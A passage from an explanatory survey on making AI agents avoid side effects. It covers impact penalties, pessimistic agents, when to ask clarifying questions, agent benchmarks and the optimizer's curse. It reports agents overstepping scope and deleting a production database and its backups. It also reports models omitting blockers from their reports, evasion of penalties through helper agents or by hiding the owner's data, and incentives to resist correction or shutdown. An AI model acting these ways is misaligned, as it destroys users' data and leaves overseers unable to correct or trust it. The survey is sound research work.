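Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but only closing the door is welcome. Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the two by cause. The vase's survival is a result of completing the task, so the agent should leave it alone, while the open door is only a by-product of getting to the shop. With a causal model of the task, a designer could protect everything that follows from the goal and let the agent undo the rest. They have no general version of this method for tasks without a clear end point. They also criticize the simpler fix of rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, because the continuing reward could outweigh the penalty for later side effects and gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

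All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. If a self-driving car on a motorway does nothing, it crashes, and almost anything else it does looks acceptable by comparison.

### Larger worlds

The method in the 2020 study by Krakovna and colleagues rewards the agent for remaining able to complete future tasks, but counts a task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. In games without randomness, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The agent avoided both side effects and interference in every game where exact calculation was feasible. In the hardest game, with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural network to estimate the values caused 1.04 side effects per game there, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty.

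SafeLife is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in such large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, a number that a small network was trained to produce as a summary of the screen. Side effects are changes to green cells, which do not affect the task reward.

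| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent with a cruder penalty, which counts every cell that differs from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks but also earned less reward. Those worlds are static, so the agent causes almost every change. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

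These results are encouraging but limited. Turner and colleagues mostly tested agents in their training worlds. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards did not bring the expected improvement, and increasing λ eventually stopped the agent from moving.

### If the true objective arrives later

The penalties so far are plausible inventions. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, looked for a problem that something like them would solve. In their model, the agent starts with only a probability distribution over possible true objectives. At each step, the person reveals the true objective with probability p, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible.

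Let R̄(s) be the average reward of state s over the possible objectives, and V(s) the average of the best total score the agent could still achieve from s once it knew the objective. Apart from constants, the expected score of an interim policy is

Σ [(1 − p)γ]ⁱ · E[(1 − p)·R̄(sᵢ) + p·V(sᵢ)]

where i counts the steps and γ is the discount factor. Now subtract p·V(bᵢ) from each term, where bᵢ is the state after i steps of doing nothing. The agent's choices don't affect bᵢ, so the best policy stays the same. Dividing by 1 − p turns the reward at each step into

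R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1 − p) · E[V(bᵢ) − V(sᵢ)]

This is an impact penalty that measures change as the loss of ability to serve the possible objectives. The weight p/(1 − p) is the odds of correction at each step.

Suppose deleting the raw measurements saves storage costs, which raises the average reward by 1 per step, but lowers the average score achievable after correction by 20. Deleting is worthwhile only if 20·p/(1 − p) is less than 1, or p is below 1/21. If the owner usually gives feedback within 10 steps, the assistant should keep the files. If she takes 100 steps, it should delete them. The weight p/(1 − p) therefore depends on how soon correction will come, whereas the 2019 paper loosely describes λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward is. If correction never comes, the penalty vanishes, and the agent does best by maximizing the average reward.

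The derivation supports the general form of an impact penalty but not the details of existing penalties. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing method from their model. In their formula, the baseline only adds a constant, so it can't cause offsetting or interference. In AUP and relative reachability, the baseline matters because those penalties take absolute values or ignore gains.

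Their formula also rewards an agent for gaining power, because the penalty turns negative if the agent becomes more capable than it would have been by doing nothing. This makes sense in the model, where correction arrives whatever the agent does and the agent then puts all its abilities to good use. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might use those abilities to prevent the correction. In the 2020 experiments, an agent given a version of the future-task reward without a baseline, which closely resembles their formula, took the sushi off the belt.

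To test the model, they revealed the true objective after 10 steps and compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty. For random objectives, AUP did better 78% of the time in the crate game, but only 49% of the time in the game with a person in the way. When the true objective was to reach the goal without side effects, AUP was ahead by 472 and 495 points in the two games. When it was the opposite, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20. This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, because an agent that can still serve either a goal or its opposite can wait to learn which one is right.

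### What counts as small

Measures of change contain value judgements, even when they look neutral. Suppose sorting the drafts moves 400 files and deleting the raw measurements removes three. If we count changed files, deletion is the smaller change.

Relative reachability counts irreversible changes as larger, but it doesn't account for which of them matter. Suppose the assistant can delete files but not restore them. Deleting any one file makes half of all possible combinations of files unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 whether the file is a worthless temporary file or the only copy of the measurements. Deleting ten temporary files has a penalty of 0.999, almost twice the penalty for destroying the measurements. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps learned from human feedback. That would help, but it brings back the problem of finding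 out what people want.

Choosing the auxiliary rewards in AUP means judging which changes matter. If the only auxiliary reward in the crate game were for having the crate in the corner, AUP would penalize the agent that pushed it to the right.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. Two reactions have the same useful output, but one produces 10 kilos of toxic waste and the other produces 50 kilos of oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction however large its weight, until it is so strong that the plant shuts down. Such a penalty also discourages good surprises, such as a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

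Small actions can also have large but unimportant effects. In a chaotic system like the weather, almost anything an agent does eventually changes the details. An agent that predicts well enough to foresee this would incur a large penalty for every action, and lowering the penalty's weight would also lower the penalty for causing a hurricane. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of comparing two specific histories. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this approach.

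The useful range of weights can also be narrow. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that a single step down may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. The range in the crate example, from 6 to 360, is wide, but we used our knowledge of which route was safe to find it. The researchers in the 2018 experiments also relied on such knowledge when they chose the weight that gave the best true performance.

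### Getting around the penalty

AUP measures what the agent can do, and the owner's abilities count only if the auxiliary rewards cover them. Suppose the assistant moves the raw measurements to a location that only it can open. The assistant can still do everything it could before, so the penalty may be close to zero even though the owner has lost access to her data.

Building a helper agent is a more general way around the penalty. Suppose the assistant writes a second program that pursues the proxy objective with no penalty and doesn't take orders from the assistant. If the program doesn't change the assistant's own abilities, the penalty for creating it is small. Under the stepwise baseline, the assistant isn't penalized for what the program does next, because the program would have done the same if the assistant had done nothing at that step.

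The possible repairs all have drawbacks:

- Measuring change from the start of the task would keep the helper's work in the account, but it would bring back offsetting.
- Counting the helper's actions as the assistant's own requires a test for what a helper is, and a scheduled script or an email to a colleague might qualify.
- Measuring the owner's abilities directly requires a model of the owner.

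*Towards a New Impact Measure* quotes the demanding standard that an impact measure must detect every kind of change a clever strategy could produce. None of the measures described here meets it.

### Symptom or source

Supporters of mild optimization can object that impact penalties don't address the cause of large side effects, which on this view is that a system maximizes an imperfect objective. A system with an impact penalty still maximizes, and its new objective is also only a proxy. Offsetting, helper agents and the chemical plant are all examples of a system exploiting the errors in that proxy.

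The reply is that mild optimization doesn't fix the underlying problem either, because the objective is still wrong. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a quantilizer still takes harmful actions some of the time. It also needs a reference policy, which may not exist for a new task, and it cannot detect when an action is irreversible.

In the clean-up example from the section on quantilizers, thorough sorting scored 8 and deleting everything scored 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 deleted everything at random, once in 10,000 times. An agent that maximizes the score minus an impact penalty makes the same choice every time. It never deletes everything if the penalty for deletion exceeds the penalty for sorting by more than 2, and always does if the difference is less than 2.

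The objection is right that any penalty a system maximizes against becomes a target, and this gets worse as systems get better at searching for plans. But that doesn't mean mild optimization can replace impact penalties, because the two use different information. A system could quantilize a score that includes an impact penalty. The quantilizer would limit how often the system exploits errors in the penalty, and the penalty would remove some harmful actions from the top of the ranking.

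Neither method gives the system good goals. *Towards a New Impact Measure* concedes that even a safe measure might leave us with unaligned agents that do small bad things instead of big ones. Turner and colleagues add in their 2022 paper that having a formula for cautious behaviour doesn't mean knowing how to train a system that reliably follows it.

### Tests on language-model agents

Side effects are common among current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something unauthorized, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others. It also varied by a factor of 4.7 among models that completed similar shares of the tasks, so a high success rate doesn't imply few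 side effects.

No published work seems to test relative reachability or the original AUP on language-model agents. Both require estimates of what the agent could achieve from each state, which are hard to get for an agent with access to email and the web. The closest test, in Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), replaced those estimates with the judgements of other language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical actions. Five smaller models scored each available action on matters such as harm and honesty. The penalty was the total difference between an action's scores and those of a baseline action, the one with the fewest violations.

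They also adjusted the weight during play, according to the rule

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

where α is the rate of avoidable violations the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps each, the results were:

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
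| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, violations fell by about two fifths with no loss of reward, but stricter targets reduced reward. In a second test, on programming tasks, the rate of unwanted outcomes again stayed close to the target, and the agent solved fewer tasks than without the penalty.

This method keeps the form of AUP but loses its original appeal, which was that random goals could stand in for human values. The overseers' instructions specify the values instead, and somebody has to label violations as they happen. In return, the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty's weight.

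The weight λ also can't settle without mistakes. With η = 0.1 and a 5% target, one full violation raises λ by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean steps cancel out one violation. The controller keeps lowering λ until another violation occurs. That may be acceptable for minor lapses, but not for deleting the only copy of something, and Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. For irreversible actions, a direct rule is simpler. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's tool calls when their effects would be hard to reverse.

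## Cautious defaults, reversible actions and asking first

Penalties and reference policies fill the gaps in an instruction with assumptions, which work like priors. The assistant could instead ask the owner what she meant, and her answer would be new data. In the two-number example, measuring x1 as well as the sum would determine both numbers without a guess. Asking is therefore an alternative to regularization, and the assistant needs a default only for whatever the answers leave open.

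The assistant's question has to address what the instructions leave open. A vague question adds little information, like a second reading that nearly repeats the first. If the assistant asks the owner of a folder how she would like it cleaned up, she may reply that she wants it tidy. It would get a more useful answer by asking whether it may delete the raw measurements.

### When a question is worth its cost

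Suppose the owner writes "delete the old drafts folder", and two folders fit the description. The assistant is 80% sure which one she means. Her loss is 10 if it deletes the wrong folder and she can't restore it, 1 if she can restore it, and 1 if she has to answer a question.

| What the assistant does | Expected cost if deletion is permanent | Expected cost if she can restore the folder |
|---|---|---|
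| Deletes the likelier folder | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Asks first | 1 | 1 |

An assistant should ask before deleting anything permanently, but go ahead if the deletion can be undone. A question that would settle what the user wants is worth asking when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the inconvenience of asking. If a mistaken permanent deletion is ten times as bad as that inconvenience, the assistant should be more than 90% sure before going ahead without asking.

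The AI can also make a mistake less harmful by moving the folder to a holding area for a month instead of deleting it. If the move itself adds a loss of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is lower than for either asking or deleting permanently. But the owner can restore the folder only if she notices in time that it is gone. If there is an even chance that she doesn't, the average loss from a mistake is 5.5, the total expected loss rises to 1.6, and asking is better again.

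*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. This measure helps an agent choose between questions, but it isn't enough to determine whether to ask at all. The uncertainty about the two folders is 0.72 bits in both columns of the table, but the question is worth asking in only one.

The calculation also depends on the 80% being right. A model that has settled on one reading, as in the semantic collapse described earlier, may act as if that reading were 99% likely. It would then calculate an expected loss of 0.1 from a permanent deletion and go ahead, even if one owner in five meant the other folder.

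### Acting on the worst plausible reading

An agent can plan for the worst reading of a task instead of the most likely one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyse an idealized agent that does this. It starts with a prior over world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards after any series of actions. At every step, the agent lists these models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a fixed level β. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of the listed models.

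In the two-folder example, an agent with β = 0.95 considers both readings, so permanently deleting either folder looks bad. With β = 0.75, it considers only the likelier reading and deletes that folder. This method can therefore leave out the least probable candidates, whereas minimax regret gave a far-fetched candidate as much influence as any other. But the cut-off is sharp. If the probability of the likelier reading falls from 76% to 74%, the agent with β = 0.75 starts considering the other reading too, and its choice can flip. Pessimism alone therefore doesn't satisfy Hadamard's third condition, though Cohen and Hutter don't discuss it in those terms.

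A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent. The agent estimates how well the mentor would do, using one world-model and one model of the mentor drawn at random from its current beliefs. It defers to the mentor if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case score of zero, the lowest possible.

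Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as the loss of the only copy of the owner's measurements. Call the event E. One of the agent's world-models matches reality exactly until E happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever. Since the two models make identical predictions until then, no evidence can favour the true model over this gloomy one while E hasn't happened. If β is high enough, the gloomy model stays on the list, and any plan that would cause E at the next step scores zero in the worst case. The agent must then choose something else or defer. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

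(1 − β)/w

where w is the prior probability of the gloomy model. If w is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999.

Nobody has to describe E in advance or even recognize it as bad. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero. The results rest on several assumptions:

- The true world is among the agent's models.
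- A program can detect E within the limits on time and memory that define those models.
- The rewards the agent actually receives always stay above some positive minimum.
- The mentor is available at every step. For the agent to avoid a catastrophe altogether, the mentor must also not cause it.

The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run except with very simple world-models. Choosing β raises the same difficulty as in the section on penalty strength, because the right value depends on w, which nobody is likely to know for a real catastrophe. The guarantee also applies to good and bad events alike, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid obscure disasters will also avoid many new events that would be welcome. Finally, the guarantee covers only events that have never happened before. Once the mentor has deleted one irreplaceable file, "an irreplaceable file is lost" is no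 longer a new event, although "the raw measurements are lost" still is.

### Rules for agents

Developers give their models written rules instead of a β. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands a request to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files. To reduce this risk, the Model Spec says the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It also lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds as ways to limit the damage from mistakes in carrying out a task.

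The rules do not require agents to ask about everything. In a later explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. This behavior is close to the rule in the two-folder example.

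In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful while avoiding unsafe actions. It acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks, and suggests that Claude keep working and make its choices easy to reverse. But it wants special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

These rules resemble impact penalties, but they don't specify a baseline, a measure of change or a weight, so they rely on the model's judgement about which changes matter. This can be an advantage, because a model that has learned what measurements are for is unlikely to rank them below a few temporary files, as relative reachability did. But that judgement comes from the same training that produces the model's wrong guesses about instructions.

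An ordinary impact penalty still applies to a deletion after the owner has approved it, whereas under the written rules her approval is normally enough for the agent to go ahead. The 2022 model by Turner and colleagues is closer to the rules, because its penalty applies only until the person reveals the true objective. The agent in that model has to wait for the person to reveal it, but an agent that can ask may learn it sooner.

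A penalty built into an agent's objective affects all its choices, but a written rule has an effect only when the model follows it, so we need to look at what agents do.

### Whether agents ask

Ji and colleagues recorded what agents did both when they acted and when they held back. They built 69 routine software operations jobs and worded the instructions for each in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague. The agents could run commands without confirmation. A program checked what had changed, and a language model sorted the runs where the agent took no action into questions, refusals and deferrals, such as describing a plan and stopping.

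| Harness and model | Right action only | Wrong target or too broad | Asked | Refused or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 12.6% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 28.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

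The rows don't add up to 100% because some runs fit none of the columns. DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked, and it had the most correct actions as well as the most harmful ones. A benchmark that counted only finished jobs would have ranked it first. The harness also affected how often Codex-5.1-mini asked, which was three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool.

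Half of the instructions involved a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. The calculation for the two folders implies that agents should ask far more often there. But they acted in 64.0% of these high-stakes runs, compared with 65.5% of the low-stakes runs, and refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 47.1% of the high-stakes runs and 42.0% of the low-stakes runs.

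Ji and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an ambiguous target raises an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, while danger alone doesn't point to any missing fact. Most of the models were small, and the high-stakes versions differed only in wording, so stronger models might respond more to high stakes.

Huang and colleagues tested stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a similar pattern. Agents that asked a question got no reply. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers took each run that contained a question and replaced its result with the same agent's average on that task when given full instructions.

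| What the instructions left out | Success without replies | Estimated success with full answers |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents have to ask before answers can help them, and these agents rarely asked about constraints, probably because a missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal. The estimates are probably too optimistic, because they assume that a single question would recover all the missing information.

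The timing of questions also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, running each model 100 times with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively. That may be early enough when the task is to write a report, but in a clean-up the model could already have deleted the files.

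### Fewer improper actions, more unreported obstacles

All of these models are now at least one generation old, and the evidence on destructive actions by newer models comes mainly from their developers. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that, in realistic browsing and workplace tests, the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorized transactions.

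In November 2026 OpenAI tested the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two other tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under "Blocker Deception".

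The two results support opposite conclusions. The case for acting without asking depends on the owner noticing mistakes in time to undo them. Suppose the assistant can't find last year's budget, builds a summary from an older copy and doesn't mention it. Nothing has been destroyed, and the owner could easily correct the summary, but she has no reason to check it.

The lower rate of improper actions should also be read with some caution. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, citing the system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing that it was in a test. It may therefore behave less carefully in real use. In a later review of users' experiences, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one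 commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that greater ability hasn't removed the need to ask users what they want.

### A deleted database

In 2026, according to a second-hand account by Ji and colleagues, a coding agent deleted the production database and volume-level backups of PocketOS, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on the company's system. The agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. The user meant it to stay there, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit.

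On this account, the instruction was underspecified because its wording allowed both working only in staging and changing whatever seemed to be in the way. The incident therefore fits the comparison with ill-posed problems. A prior based on what people usually mean by a staging task would have ruled out changing the production database, and so would asking first.

But the account doesn't make clear whether the agent was also under a standing rule against destructive commands. If it was, the deletion was at least partly disobedience, and the comparison with an ill-posed problem no longer fits. The rule would be data that already excluded deletion, so the solution wouldn't be ambiguous, and a better prior wouldn't help a solver that ignores its data. Permissions that prevented the agent from deleting anything in production would have worked in either case.

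If losing the database is 10,000 times as bad as having to answer a question, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.99% sure of its target. Backups can make a deletion reversible, but here the agent deleted those as well. The agent also has to estimate how hard a mistake would be to undo, and it can be wrong about that and about the target at the same time.

### When waiting does harm

So far, asking a question has taken only the owner's attention. Suppose instead that the disk holding her folder will fill up tonight and stop an experiment, and she won't read messages until morning. The assistant is again 80% sure which old folder she can spare. Deleting the wrong one is a loss of 10, and losing a night of the experiment is a loss of 5. The expected loss is then 2 for guessing, 5 for doing nothing without asking, and 6 for asking and waiting, which also takes her attention. The two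 options that seem cautious are therefore worse than guessing. Moving a folder to another disk would be better than all three.

Inaction baselines had this weakness in the previous section. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't, because it has no built-in preference for inaction. If doing nothing leads to disaster in one of the plausible models, it gets a poor worst-case score too. When every option looks disastrous, the agent defers to its mentor, but Cohen and Hutter assume that the mentor responds at once and that asking has no downside.

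An assistant still needs a default for when its owner is asleep and can't answer questions. In Codex, OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions in some cases and waits in others. It therefore still needs a prior even when it can ask, because it has to decide which cases can wait.

The tests described here provide little evidence about the harm from waiting. Huang and colleagues come closest, since the gap between 12.5% and 36.6% in their results is an estimate of how many tasks go unfinished because questions about the goal go unanswered. But none of the studies measured damage that occurred because an agent held back.

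### Too many questions

Questions also become less useful when there are too many. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic gave users' fatigue with approving prompts as a reason for introducing a mode that asks less often. The high approval rate may only mean that most of the proposed actions are fine. But if users have stopped reading the prompts, the prompts provide very little protection.

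Suppose the owner approves nine requests in ten without reading them, at a loss of 0.1 each, and reads the tenth carefully, at a loss of 1. For the permanent deletion in the two-folder example, asking then has an expected loss of 1.99, compared with 2 for guessing and 1 for asking an owner who always reads the request. The unread approvals remove almost all the benefit of asking, and in the worst case the assistant deletes the wrong folder with her recorded approval.

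Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't produce the right balance. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. The paper proposes training with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer, so a vague question gets a small reward. The other depends on whether the query was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. Somebody has to label the ambiguous queries, and those labels don't include how serious a mistake would be.

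In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded the intended scope far more often on shared systems than on jobs that changed a single bounded object, such as a branch or a build file. The rates were 14.4% to 37.6% of runs for the bounded jobs, 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. They therefore consider full autonomy reasonable for the bounded jobs, but would keep a person's approval for the shared systems. A fixed rule like this takes less of the owner's attention than asking on every system, and it doesn't rely on the agent to notice a gap in its instructions.

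## Where the comparison with inverse problems fails

The theorems on regularization describe what happens as the data improve. In Clason's version, the readings differ from error-free readings by at most δ. A regularization method is then a rule whose worst-case distance from the minimum-norm solution shrinks to zero along with δ. For this to be a useful guarantee, five things have to be true:

1. The problem has a true solution, which exists before anyone looks for it.
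2. A fixed and known map turns that solution into data.
3. The error in the data has a limit.
4. The truth is small by the chosen measure of size.
5. The solver can't alter the data or the thing that the data describe.

If the true solution isn't small, the method still converges, but possibly to the wrong answer, as in the two-number example. Nobody needs to state the last assumption for a scanner, but AI tasks can violate it and the other four.

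### Preferences that don't exist yet

To infer what the owner of the project folder meant, we have to assume that she meant something definite. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are often incomplete. It gives the example of someone who can either stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may have no preference between the two options without finding them equally good.

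Such a gap is different from a tie, and no single score can represent it. Suppose the raw measurements come from patients, and the owner can't decide whether to keep them for research or delete them to protect the patients' privacy. If the options were tied, a small bonus for keeping the measurements, such as a free month of storage, would lead her to keep them, but she finds that she still can't decide. Deleting, keeping, and keeping with the bonus would then all need the same score, although she clearly prefers keeping with the bonus to keeping without it.

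She may also form her preference only when somebody asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision as evaluating the options by several values, weighing those values against one another where possible, and then choosing. The wording of a question can affect the weighing. Suppose she keeps 60% of such files when the question mentions research first, and 30% when it mentions privacy first. A learner that assumes one fixed preference and sees both versions equally often will estimate 45%. After 10,000 answers, the margin of error is about one percentage point, but the estimate still depends on the mix of questions as much as on the owner.

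In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion, calling the project of specifying human values "ill-posed as a complete solution to alignment". He doesn't refer to Hadamard, but part of his argument amounts to saying that Hadamard's first condition, that a solution exists, fails. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. The utility function that an assistant tries to estimate would then not exist, and Bayes' rule can't reduce uncertainty about a quantity that isn't well defined. Averaging two weighings of a parcel that disagree makes sense because the parcel has one weight, but there is no such reason to average two conflicting values.

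This goes too far for many tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share much of the criticism, but they accept a single score in narrow contexts where people are willing to trade one value for another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Most of a folder clean-up fits this description, but the patients' data do not. They also discuss aiming at what a person would want if she were better informed. There is then a hidden truth to recover for people who are still discovering what they want, but not for people whose values really change. They propose aiming instead at the norms of a role. People might agree that a good assistant doesn't destroy patient records without asking, even if the folder's owner has no settled preference about them.

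The objection is also much weaker when applied to the problem of choosing behaviour. Whether a stated objective has a best policy, whether it has only one, and whether that policy is stable are all questions about the objective itself. Xu's proof that an entropy bonus makes the policy unique and stable holds whether or not anybody has a true objective. The bound for quantilizers is even more helpful here, because it applies to every non-negative cost at once, so nobody has to weigh one cost against another. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm to research as ordinary clean-ups do on average, and the same limit applies to harm to privacy.

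Without a true objective, we cannot say that a policy is close to the right one. We also lose some of the rules for setting a penalty's strength, such as those that use a proxy's correlation with the true reward, because that correlation is undefined.

### A map that changes

The designers of a scanner know the matrix A. The corresponding map for an instruction covers everything between what the owner wants and what she types, including her mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that her behaviour can't reveal it. If we had a map that was only slightly wrong, we could treat the discrepancy as extra error in the data.

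Spizzirri argues that the use of AI also changes the map. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent when people take this to mean explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" now has two meanings that the training data didn't separate, and new ratings won't help if raters can't tell which explanations match the system's actual reasoning.

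He considers this a different kind of problem from an ordinary change in the data. It looks more like the ambiguity in the review-folder example. The owner's behaviour after the software update supplied the missing information in that example, but raters who can't recognize a false explanation can't supply it here.

### Choosing the most overrated option

In an inverse problem, the noise is already in the readings when the solver starts. But when an assistant chooses among scored options, each score has its own error, so choosing the highest score favors options that were scored too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its score, even if every score is right on average.

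The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example in which three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so that is the expected disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate. With 100 worthless options it would be 2.5, and with 10,000 it would be 3.9. Each estimate is as accurate as before, but the highest one tends to have a larger error when there are more options.

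A strict limit on the size of every error would contain the problem. But testing on a sample usually shows only the typical error, and rare errors can be far larger, especially if the error distribution is heavy-tailed.

Regularization helps here too. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayes' rule. If true values vary around zero with variance s², and a score's error has variance σ², the adjusted estimate is the score divided by 1 + σ²/s². This is Tikhonov's formula for a single unknown that we measure directly. With s² = 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6 and becomes the better choice. If all the errors have the same variance, the adjustment corrects the value we expect but doesn't change which option we choose.

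Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round a model proposed four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of test questions. Hu and Tang measured the real accuracy on another 600 questions that played no part in the selection. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were improvements, depending on the setting.

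Shrinking the scores improved the estimates but not the final results. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, shrinking brought the winners' average measured advantage from 5.0 points above the real one to within 0.6 points of it. Yet an acceptance rule based on Bayes' rule, with a prior from pilot runs, did not beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scored higher. One possible reason is that new versions have to beat a current score that is too high because of luck, which makes the simple rule stricter than it looks. Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect.

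Testing the chosen instructions on fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although with 64 questions a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. This works only when the choice itself can be tested. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a model is accurate on past data, including data set aside for checking, and still recommends a treatment with a large predicted benefit and no real one. Past data are sparse for that treatment, so the model's error there hardly affects its measured accuracy. An assistant considering whether to delete the only copy of something has a similar problem, because it can't try the deletion first to see how the owner reacts.

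### Solvers that change the data

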